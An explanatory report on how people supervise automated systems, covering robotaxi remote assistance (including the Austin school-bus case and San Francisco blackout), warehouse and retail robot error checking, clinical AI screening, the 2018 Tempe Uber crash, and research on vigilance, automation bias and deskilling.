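On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

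The car did well on Koopman's first condition because it stopped, identified the right question and had time to wait for an answer. Waymo had already issued its school-bus recall by then. The preliminary report doesn't explain why the assistant got the answer wrong. The assistant's location rules out overseas staffing as the cause, and a network delay of a fraction of a second is unlikely to be the cause because the bus's signals were on before and after the answer.

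All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office says that the Austin case casts doubt on this, and it does for an important kind of advice, the kind a car can't check for itself. In an example from the newsletter Changing Lanes, an assistant tells a car that the left lane is open, and the car can use its own sensors to check that the lane is clear. The Austin car couldn't check the answer it got, because it had asked about the thing it was unsure of. It could still have avoided a child in its path, but it had no independent way of knowing that it was supposed to wait.

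A second assistant could check answers like this one, but this would require more staff and a longer wait. A rule that takes fewer resources would be to require stronger evidence for "go" than for "stay", since waiting a little longer behind a school bus does much less harm than passing it.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to. But during the outage, they sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

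The first traffic signals went dark around noon and caused few problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests to remote assistants rose well above their usual level and answers slowed down, according to Waymo's filing to California's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026). Some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, Waymo cars made 1,593 stops in the affected area that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. Only 829 Waymo cars drove in the area during those hours, so some stopped more than once. Some accounts, including one from SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, mistook the number of stops for the number of cars and reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says that not all of the stops were at dark traffic signals. After more than 96 per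 cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and police or firefighters moved two more.

The blocked Waymo cars still delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire, according to SFCTA. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. A state law that took effect in July 2026 requires companies to connect such callers to a person within 30 seconds.

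Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. The software does seem to have recognised dark signals, since the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But its designers also had the cars stop and wait for confirmation, with no good alternative when nobody answered. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, may belong in a lower class of automation that relies on a person to take over.

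### Why a good ratio can fail

A simple model shows how quickly enough assistants can become too few. Suppose that 2,000 cars are on the road and 70 assistants are on duty. Each car drives for 30 minutes on average, asks a question and waits for the answer, which takes an assistant 40 seconds. (Apart from the 70 assistants, these numbers are invented.) The average number of assistants who are busy at any moment is

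$$2000 \times \frac{40}{1800 + 40} \approx 43.$$

If the cars request help independently, this number has a standard deviation of about 7. Seventy assistants is therefore about four standard deviations above the average need, so almost every car gets an answer at once. A manager might conclude that the company has too many assistants.

Now a power cut hits a city with 600 of the cars, and each of those asks a question after every 5 minutes of driving instead of every 30. The 70 assistants can answer at most 105 questions a minute, but the cars would ask about 150 if they got prompt answers. A queue forms. It doesn't grow forever, because a car that is waiting can't ask anything new. If the assistants answer questions in the order they arrive, the average time $T$ from question to answer, in minutes, settles where

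$$\frac{600}{5 + T} + \frac{1400}{30 + T} = 105,$$

which gives $T \approx 4.3$. About 280 of the 600 cars in the blackout are then standing still at any moment. So are about 180 cars in cities where the lights still work, because they share the same assistants.

To restore prompt answers, the company would need about 130 assistants within minutes, nearly twice as many as on a normal day. It could instead reduce the number of questions. If each car in the blackout sent a question every 15 minutes, an average of 56 assistants would be busy, and 70 would usually be enough.

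Real queues can be worse than this. Smith suggests that companies may lack good ways to sort and assign requests when there are too many, which can make delays longer than the shortage alone would. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If an assistant clears a car to go while the car in front is still waiting for its own answer, neither moves. A better system would answer the front car first and give priority to any car blocking a fire engine.

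Waymo has mostly tried to reduce the number of questions its cars send to remote assistants. It now gets an alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and it can mark a whole region as blacked out. In Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, the company's product director says that cars in such a region don't need to contact an assistant at dark traffic lights. Waymo also says it has improved its staffing for major incidents, but it wouldn't tell the city how many people it had added.

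Having the cars ask for fewer confirmations is sensible, because each request causes a longer delay when many cars ask at once. Under Chow's rule, a car should then accept a higher chance of error before it asks. But the confirmations presumably caught some mistakes, and the cars will now make those decisions alone. Even if none of the 7,000 crossings led to a crash, the true crash rate could be as high as about one in 2,300 by the rule of three, and assistants had helped with some of those crossings.

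The fix also depends on the company recognising the kind of emergency. Koopman warns that robotaxi companies should plan for hurricanes and earthquakes before one happens. An earthquake could put rubble in the streets and knock out the lights, so the cars would face many different problems, and no single message to the fleet would solve them all. It might also take down the mobile network, and then the cars couldn't reach an assistant. The companies say their vehicles would then pull over or come to a safe stop, but hundreds of stopped cars could obstruct an evacuation.

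### Delivery robots and home robots

Remote driving is easier to justify for a robot that delivers food along the pavement. At 4 mph, it moves only about half a metre during a 300-millisecond delay, and it is light enough that most collisions would be minor. Coco, a Los Angeles company, started with people driving its delivery robots remotely and gradually automated more of the work. In 2025 it still used remote operators when a robot met an obstacle it couldn't handle.

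A small robot can usually stop and wait without much danger, but one that stops on a narrow pavement can force a wheelchair user into the road. In January 2026 a train in Miami hit a Coco robot that had stopped on the tracks. Coco blamed a rare hardware failure. A remote operator can't drive a robot away if its motors don't respond.

Humanoid robots for the home rely on people much more. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a \$20,000 household robot. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried it before the launch and reported that a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled everything she saw it do. The robot took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. 1X planned to have staff operate customers' robots for chores the software couldn't yet do, and to use recordings of that work as training data.

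An operator who controls every movement can look after only one robot at a time. Home robots therefore can't match the savings Waymo gets from sharing 70 people among 3,000 cars until their software can do most of a chore alone. Many households could also need an operator at the same time, since they want the dishes done after dinner, although dishes can wait until a quieter hour, unlike a car at a junction.

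The operator also sees the inside of someone's home. 1X said owners would have to approve each session and could blur people in the video and mark rooms as off limits. These controls protect privacy, but they can hide what the operator needs to see. If the software blurs a toddler standing beside an open dishwasher, the operator has to judge how close the robot's arm can safely go without seeing the child clearly.

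## What do human checkers do in warehouses, shops and clinics?

While remote assistants wait for a machine to ask for help, output checkers review its work whether or not it has asked.

Suppose a robot sorts 10,000 parcels a day into cages for different towns and sometimes picks the wrong cage. Staff could check every parcel before it leaves. This catches the most errors but takes the most labour, so organisations are tempted to drop it, as Michigan's unemployment agency did when it let MiDAS decide some fraud cases without human review. Staff could instead check a random sample, or only the parcels the robot flags as doubtful. An auditor could also go through the records a month later, when complaints have come in. The auditor would know more than anyone on the sorting line did, but the missorted parcels would already have gone to the wrong towns.

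### What a sample can find

If a share $p$ of the parcels are in the wrong cage, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains at least one of them is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

Staff who check a sample of 300 parcels have a 95 per cent chance of finding an error that affects one parcel in 100, but only a 3 per cent chance of finding one that affects one in 10,000. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding the rarer error, they would have to check about 30,000 parcels, or three days' work by the robot. These figures assume that checkers recognise every error in front of them, but people miss some.

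Sampling therefore works well for measuring common errors but often misses rare ones. It also corrects few of the errors that exist. If 100 of the day's 10,000 parcels are in the wrong cage, a sample of 300 will contain about three of them, and the other 97 or so will leave the building uncorrected.

Checkers can do much better if they know where to look. Suppose the one-in-10,000 error affects only parcels with handwritten labels, which make up 1 per cent of the total. Among those parcels the error rate is one in 100, so checkers who already suspect handwriting can sample 300 of them and have a 95 per cent chance of finding the error.

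Checking only flagged parcels saves the most labour, but it misses every error the robot doesn't flag. A manager can estimate the number of these errors by also checking a small random sample of unflagged parcels. Complaints are a less reliable guide, because a customer who receives something valuable by mistake may not report it.

### How a correction becomes a repair

A checker who moves a parcel to the right cage fixes one error. To prevent similar errors, engineers can turn the correction into a written rule, a training example or a test.

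Plus One Robotics, an American company whose software guides parcel-picking arms, does the first two. Robotics 24/7's *How supervised autonomy keeps robot arms moving* describes a rule for when an arm picks up two parcels at once. A second camera covers the spot where the arm puts parcels down. In a version for the courier DHL, if the camera records two parcels, the conveyor runs backwards and drops them into a reject bin. An employee sorts them out while the arm keeps working.

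When the confidence of Plus One's software is too low for it to choose a parcel, a remote worker, whom the company calls a crew chief, looks at the camera picture and chooses one. The company labels these choices and uses them to train the next version of the software, which may then be able to handle that kind of package without human help.

Plus One deliberately excludes some corrections from what its software learns. If a box bursts, the arm might pick up the loose contents one by one and put them on the conveyor, where they would cause trouble for sorting machines built for whole parcels. The company doesn't want its software to learn this from how someone dealt with one burst box. Somebody therefore has to judge which corrections should apply generally, which is a form of quality assurance.

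Third, engineers can use the picture that caused the error as a test and run every new version of the software on it before release. As with any test set, they need to keep some of these pictures out of the training data.

After changing a system, engineers should also retest what already worked. In *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025) tried a new way of placing the suction cups on Amazon's package-sorting arms. Over a million picks with each method, in test cells resembling Amazon's warehouses, missed picks fell from 2.23 to 1.80 per cent. But the share of picks that lifted several packages at once rose from 0.84 to 0.89 per cent, perhaps because a better grip also holds a second package better. That is about 4,300 fewer missed picks and 500 more multiple picks per million, which is probably a good trade unless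 a multiple pick costs far more to fix.

### Which items warehouse robots handle

Product variety has been the main obstacle for picking robots. PYMNTS's *AI Solves the SKU Problem That Stalled Warehouse Automation* (2026) describes a Swiss warehouse that stocks more than 60,000 kinds of product. Its operator, MS Direct, first tested a robot that failed because many of the products were unknown to it. A newer robot from the German company Sereact chooses its grip based on an object's shape, material and colour, without training on that product. MassRobotics' *MS Direct and Sereact automate night shift picking with AI* reports that the newer robot handles about 1,500 single-item orders a day.

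Other companies still divide the work between robots and people. Amazon says its Vulcan robots can pick and stow about 75 per cent of the item types in its warehouses, and that a robot can alert a person to take over when it can't move an item. The online grocery company Ocado had robotic picking in 14 of its 23 automated warehouses by mid-2026, according to Ocado Group's *Half Year Results 2026* (2026). Its machines bring goods to either robotic or manual picking stations.

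### How often they fail

The most detailed public record concerns an Amazon robot that puts items away on crowded fabric shelves. In *Stow*, Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025) analyse 100,000 of the robot's attempts in a working warehouse, where people reviewed the outcome of every attempt.

| Outcome | Share of attempts | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85.9% | Nothing |
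| Item not stowed, but still in the gripper | 9.3% | The robot can try again later |
| Item fell on the floor | 3.8% | A person picks it up |
| Other problem, such as an item sticking out | 0.8% | A person puts it right |
| Item damaged | 0.2% | A person removes it |

The robots stowed an average of 224 items an hour, close to the 243 stowed by people on the same floor. At that speed, each robot has about 13 of the problems in the last three rows every hour. The failures in the second row are more frequent, but each delays the robot by only about 19 seconds. Hudson and colleagues therefore think further expansion depends mainly on reducing drops and damage.

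People also work at the start of this process, where one employee feeds three robots. The employee takes each item out of its box and checks it for damage and for things the robots shouldn't handle, such as liquids. This keeps some edge cases from reaching the robots, so the success rate applies only to items that a person has already approved.

Small error rates add up when a job has many steps. *From Pixels to Shelf* (2025) tested a shop robot on 70 stocking tasks of about ten items each. The robot placed more than 98 per cent of the items correctly, but completed only about 87 per cent of the tasks without an error. If errors were independent, a robot that placed each item correctly 98 per cent of the time would place ten in a row correctly only $0.98^{10} \approx 82$ per cent of the time. In eight of the nine failed tasks the robot still placed some items correctly, and only one task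 needed a person to step in.

Suppliers give much better figures. According to PYMNTS, Sereact's chief executive says that about one pick in 53,000 needs remote human help. Körber's *AI robotic picking systems*, a page advertising a rival product, gives one human intervention in every 300 to 400 picks. At 1,500 picks a day, Sereact's rate would mean one request every five weeks, and Körber's would mean about four a day. The companies may be counting different things, since Sereact's figure covers only remote help and could leave out a worker who walks over to free a jammed item. Amazon's figures count failures whether or not anyone stepped in. A buyer comparing these robots needs to know the total staff time per thousand picks, including time spent on errors found later.

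### Who clears the failures, and how long it takes

Human checkers can resolve some failures just by giving an answer, but others require physical work. In the tests in *Cortex 2.0* (2026), people had to intervene when a dropped screw rolled out of the robot's reach, and when the robot repeatedly tried to grasp a screw it couldn't get at. They also had to move screws that it had put in the wrong compartment. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes a robot that sometimes picked up several bags and dropped one outside the box. Machines also wear out. The head of operations at Plus One told Robotics & Automation News (2026) that a hose may tear after half a million cycles, in a place that laboratory tests didn't predict.

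The kind of failure matters more for staffing than the failure rate does. If an arm makes 25 picks a minute, roughly the pace Plus One's customers need, and fails on 1 per cent of them, it fails once every four minutes of running. Plus One says a remote answer takes about six seconds. The other two times in the table are invented.

| How staff deal with the failure | Staff time | Does the arm wait? | Picks per hour | Arms per person, at most |
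|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote answer | 6 seconds | Yes | 1,463 | 41 |
| Reject bin, sorted by hand | 20 seconds | No | 1,500 | 12 |
| Someone walks over and clears a jam | 3 minutes | Yes | 857 | 2.3 |

At a 1 per cent failure rate, one person can look after about 40 arms if the failures are questions that can be answered remotely, but barely two if they are jams. The real numbers would be lower, because failures don't arrive at even intervals. Even so, turning half the jams into questions for a remote worker would save a company far more labour than reducing all failures by a tenth.

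### Just Walk Out

Amazon's Just Walk Out shops have no tills. Cameras and sensors track what each shopper takes, and the shopper gets a bill after leaving. The Information, a technology news site, reported in May 2023 that more than 1,000 people in India worked on the system. According to the summary in *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, people reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in mid-2022, while Amazon's target was 20 to 50.

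The story spread widely in April 2024, when Amazon was removing the system from its own grocery shops. Gizmodo wrote that the cashiers had simply moved off-site and watched people shop. Amazon called such reports erroneous, according to Andrew Wooden's *Amazon denies ‘Just Walk Out’ tech relies on humans watching on CCTV* (2024). It said its staff label shopping data to improve the software, as is normal for AI systems. Outsource Accelerator's *Amazon’s checkout system relies on Indian workers for human review* quotes Amazon as saying that staff may also check "a small minority of shopping visits" where the software has low confidence. Amazon also says the 70 per cent figure is inaccurate, as Pixel Envy's *Amazon’s ‘Just Walk Out’ Technology Is an Illusion* notes.

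The two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggested. The original report also said that the staff labelled video for training, and The Information complained that other outlets had distorted its story. Amazon's statement came nearly two years after the period the report covered, so the share of reviewed sales may have fallen in between. But Amazon described that share only as "a small minority", and outsiders can't tell which account of 2022 is right.

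Whether the system saves labour depends on the disputed number of reviews. If each review took three minutes (an invented figure), 700 reviews would take 35 hours for every 1,000 sales, or about two minutes a sale. A cashier might ring up a small basket in that time. Fifty reviews would take two and a half hours. Even at the higher figure, labour could cost less if the reviewers earn less than local cashiers, but the saving would come from lower wages.

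### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can save a patient's sight. In the Thai clinics where Google tried its screening software, a nurse photographed each patient's eyes and made a first assessment, and then an ophthalmologist reviewed every image. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics to find out how the software affected this work, in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. Some nurses could read the photographs better than others. Most felt able to tell whether the disease was present, but not how severe it was.

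The software was designed to reject photographs too poor to grade. This abstention is sensible when the alternative is to guess. But many clinics couldn't darken the room where nurses took the photographs, so some images came out dim or blurred. Nurses retook pictures, and some became frustrated when the software rejected an image they thought they could read themselves. A patient without a usable image had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day off work.

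Rejecting an image has almost no consequence in a laboratory, but in these clinics it sent the case to a person who wasn't in the building, and the patient bore much of the burden. A threshold that was reasonable for the software's accuracy could therefore be too strict for the clinic. Improving the lamp or darkening the room might have helped more than improving the network.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a larger study in Thailand's national screening programme, had more encouraging results. It covered 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The software gave its results on the spot and was 94.7 per cent accurate for sight-threatening disease. Clinics referred 31.5 per cent of patients to a specialist, some because of unusable images or poor eyesight.

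As a safety measure, retina specialists also read every image. The study is good evidence that the software can work in real clinics, but it doesn't show how well screening would go without that check. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, lists whether the software will save specialists' time, as hoped, among the open questions.

### Stopping the line

In 2018 Tesla found that it had automated too much of the assembly of its Model 3 car. Less than a year earlier, its chief executive, Elon Musk, had boasted that robots would give the company an advantage (Business Standard, *Humans are underrated*). Tesla then missed its first-quarter target of 2,500 cars a week. SupplyChainBrain's *Elon Musk drafts in humans after robots slow down* reports that the company tore out a complex network of conveyor belts that didn't work. Musk called the excessive automation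 his own mistake and brought in more people (Korosec, 2018, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’*). This is one executive's explanation, and the delays had several other causes.

Toyota's much older approach to automation is called jidoka, which the company loosely translates as "automation with a human touch". A machine stops as soon as it detects an abnormality, and a person then finds and removes the cause. The idea comes from a loom invented by Sakichi Toyoda. Toyota's *Section 1. The Inventions and Ideas of Sakichi Toyoda* explains that the loom shut down when a thread broke, so one worker could run several looms without watching them constantly. Toyota UK's *Jidoka* adds that workers on the line can also stop production whenever they notice something suspicious.

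Stopping a machine as soon as a fault occurs prevents a run of identical faults. Suppose a drill bit breaks and every later part is bad. If an inspector checks every 50th part, the machine will make about 25 bad parts on average before anyone notices, but a sensor that detects the broken bit can stop the machine after one. The stop also gives someone a reason to find out why the bit broke.

Amazon's stowing robot puts items on shelves where elastic bands hold them in place. In 4.8 per cent of attempts, it failed to pull the bands fully aside. Even when it detected this, it carried on, because 60 per cent of such attempts still succeeded and trying took only a few more seconds. But the bands caused 19 per cent of all dropped items. On these figures, about one in seven such attempts ended with an item on the floor because of the bands. If a person needs three minutes to pick one up, each such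 attempt takes up an average of 27 seconds of staff time, which is more than the robot would lose by giving up and starting again. Hudson and colleagues say this behaviour has to change, and are developing a model that decides when to abort.

Jidoka works best when a fault is easy to detect, like a broken thread. It can't stop a robot that packs the wrong tin of soup and registers no error. Stopping a fast line is also expensive, so DHL's reject bin lets the arm continue. But the bin also lets staff ignore why the arm keeps picking up two parcels, so someone has to count what ends up in it.

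### When checking is worth the cost

Let $c$ be the cost of checking one output, $p$ the share of outputs that are wrong, $d$ the share of errors that the checker catches, and $L$ the loss avoided by catching one. Checking everything pays if

$$p\,d\,L > c.$$

Suppose that checking a parcel costs 10 cents, the checker catches 90 per cent of errors, and catching a misrouted parcel saves \$20. Checking every parcel then pays only if more than about 0.56 per cent are misrouted. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a check saves 18 cents on average. If engineers reduce the rate to 0.1 per cent, it saves less than 2 cents, and the manager should no longer have every parcel checked.

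Checking flagged parcels may still be worthwhile. If the robot flags 2 per cent of parcels and these contain half of the remaining errors, 2.5 per cent of the flagged parcels are wrong and each check saves 45 cents.

Some errors aren't worth checking for, even if they're common. When Amazon's robot fails to stow an item but keeps hold of it, it can try again without help. A check is also wasted if the checker has no more information than the machine, as with a half-torn label. And if a shop can easily refund a wrong charge, it may be cheaper to wait for complaints than to review every sale, as long as shoppers can see what they paid for.

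The calculation goes wrong if $L$ includes only the losses of whoever pays for the checking. Under Robodebt, the government saved the cost of compliance officers, while the people who received false debts bore much of the harm. If software misses a case of eye disease, the patient may lose their sight while the software's supplier loses very little. When the loss is that large, checking every output can be worthwhile even if errors are rare.

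A manager who stops checking everything should still check a random sample, because the error rate $p$ can rise after a software update or a change in the goods. In the parcel warehouse, checking 300 parcels a day costs \$30. If the error rate jumped to 3 per cent, the sample would almost certainly reveal the increase on the first day, but if it rose from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the day's sample would have only a 26 per cent chance of containing an error.

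## How reliable are people as supervisors of automation?

The parcel warehouse calculations assumed that a checker catches 90 per cent of errors. People can do about that well when errors are common, but they do worse when errors are rare, when the machine has a good record, or when they have been watching for a long time. A robotaxi's supervisor usually faces all three conditions at once.

### Bainbridge's ironies

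*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains the problem using industrial plants run largely by computers. Designers who consider human operators unreliable automate as much of the work as possible. Operators are left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. Operators also have to watch the computer and take over if it fails.

Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. An operator who has only watched a computer for years may be a beginner again, and has to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. Such operators also lack a feel for what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before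 their shift to get one. A remote assistant called on to help a stopped robotaxi has no such preparation.

Watching the computer is also hard. The designer installs it because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to check its work. The operator can't follow every decision as the computer makes it, so they can judge only whether the results look acceptable. The computer may also compensate for a growing fault, so the operator may not see the problem until the computer can no longer correct for it. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

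Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get so little practice. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would do. If engineers can't provide one and the cost of failure is unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. (With MCAS, by contrast, Boeing relied on pilots to react within four seconds.)

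### Vigilance, complacency and automation bias

Bainbridge's evidence for the limits of attention came from experiments by the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied why wartime radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He had people spend two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in one-second steps. They had to press a key whenever the pointer jumped two steps at once, which happened at irregular intervals about 24 times an hour. They missed about 15 per cent of these double jumps in the first half-hour and roughly a quarter in each later half-hour.

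Mackworth's watchers still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps in their second hour, so Bainbridge overstated such results in concluding that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. But a test driver who misses one hazard in four is poor protection, and a good robotaxi produces far fewer hazards an hour than the 24 jumps Mackworth's watchers were shown.

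Complacency means watching an automated system too little because it usually works. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested for it in a flight simulation. People steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system dealt with engine faults, and they had to notice when it failed to respond to one. For some people the system's reliability stayed constant, and for others it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. People caught about 33 per cent of the failures when reliability was constant and about 82 per cent when it varied. In a second experiment, people only had to monitor the engine system, and they caught nearly all the failures in both conditions. Complacency therefore seems to depend both on having other work to do and on the system's reliability staying constant.

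A person can also look carefully and still accept a wrong suggestion over contrary evidence, which is called automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced dropped from about 82 to 46 per cent.

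### Why rare errors are harder to catch

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They varied only how often a tool was present. In the last column of the table, the tools stand for a machine's errors and the searchers stand for the people checking for them.

| Images containing a target | Share of targets missed | Undetected errors per 1,000 outputs |
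|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

Searchers who rarely find anything become quicker to decide that nothing is there. So as a machine makes fewer errors, the people checking it become more likely to miss those that remain. In the table, when the machine's error rate falls tenfold, from 10 to 1 per cent, the rate of undetected errors falls only about fivefold.

The better machine is still safer here. If engineers cut its error rate below 0.3 per cent, fewer errors would get through than at 1 per cent, even if the checker missed every one. But a company could underestimate undetected errors if it measured its checkers when half the cases were bad and assumed they would go on missing 7 per cent. At the 1 per cent error rate, it would expect 0.7 undetected errors per 1,000 outputs, when the true figure would be about four times as high.

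Some of these misses are probably hasty key presses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that in a simpler search, most of the effect disappeared when people could take back their last answer, although Wolfe's group still found it in harder searches. The effect also appears in real work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms showing cancer to a clinic's normal workload over several months, and radiologists missed about 30 per cent of them. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half the cases showed cancer, they missed about 12 per cent.

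### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with a test driver behind the wheel to supervise. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did as the car approached at about 44 mph.

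| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
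| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time. But whenever the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it never identified her steady path across the road. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's training for its test drivers did cover such pedestrians, and drivers told investigators they encountered them routinely.

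At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in such emergencies the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It did not warn the driver during that second. If the hardest permitted braking could still prevent a collision afterwards, the car would brake. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

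The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph. It had covered about 22 metres since the software recognised the emergency. Braking at the permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared over that whole distance would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. (This is an upper limit on the benefit, since brakes take time to build up force and Uber's software also restricted how fast they could do so.)

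The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber switched it off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements and calculated that its system would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

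With the Volvo's system off and its own software holding back, Uber depended on the test driver. She was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards it, once for 26.5 seconds continuously. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start braking in time.

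Streaming a show is a deliberate breach of the rules, so the crash is weaker evidence than Mackworth's experiment about how well people can pay attention when they are trying to. But the circumstances made complacency more likely. The driver had completed this route 73 times with the software in control, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Other test drivers had used phones too. Uber caught 18 doing so between April 2017 and February 2018, retrained nine and dismissed nine, although it seldom looked at the video from its driver-facing cameras. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the video of this driver before the crash.

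About five months earlier, Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car to record notable events on a laptop. It gave this task to the driver, through a tablet on the dashboard, so that it could run more cars. The driver then had another reason to look away from the road, and nobody beside her to notice if she did so for too long. The company had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing.

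After the crash, Uber brought back the second employee, began monitoring drivers' attention in real time, and removed the one-second delay. It also kept the Volvo's own braking system on. In Uber's simulation, the improved software started braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. A better warning or a more attentive driver might also have saved her, but the improved software didn't depend on either.

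### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

On average, combinations of people and AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95 per cent interval, 0.07 to 0.39 worse). Measuring the differences in standard deviations made it possible to compare tasks with different scoring. People usually did better with an AI's help, but when the AI was better alone, adding a person often made the results worse.

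The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI. One set of experiments illustrates the difference with two tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

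Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine, while people who are bad at it overrule the machine at the wrong times. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, which is discouraging for designers who hope to improve supervision that way.

These results varied greatly between experiments, and most came from researchers' own test platforms, not workplaces. The standard is also demanding, because a manager doesn't always know in advance whether the person or the machine will do better. More importantly for edge cases, the experiments measured average performance. A supervisor who makes a car's ordinary decisions slightly worse may still be worth having if they stop it from driving into a flood. The pooled result is good evidence against letting people overrule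 a stronger machine on routine cases, but it provides little evidence about whether they can correct its mistakes on unusual ones, which depends on who is better at those cases.

### What happens to skill

The most direct medical test of Bainbridge's claim about fading skill has come from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen as the doctor looks. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with examinations done without it in the three months after.

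The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 to 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so it seems unlikely that within three months they lost a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect instead that doctors who get used to the software's help become less focused and less motivated without it.

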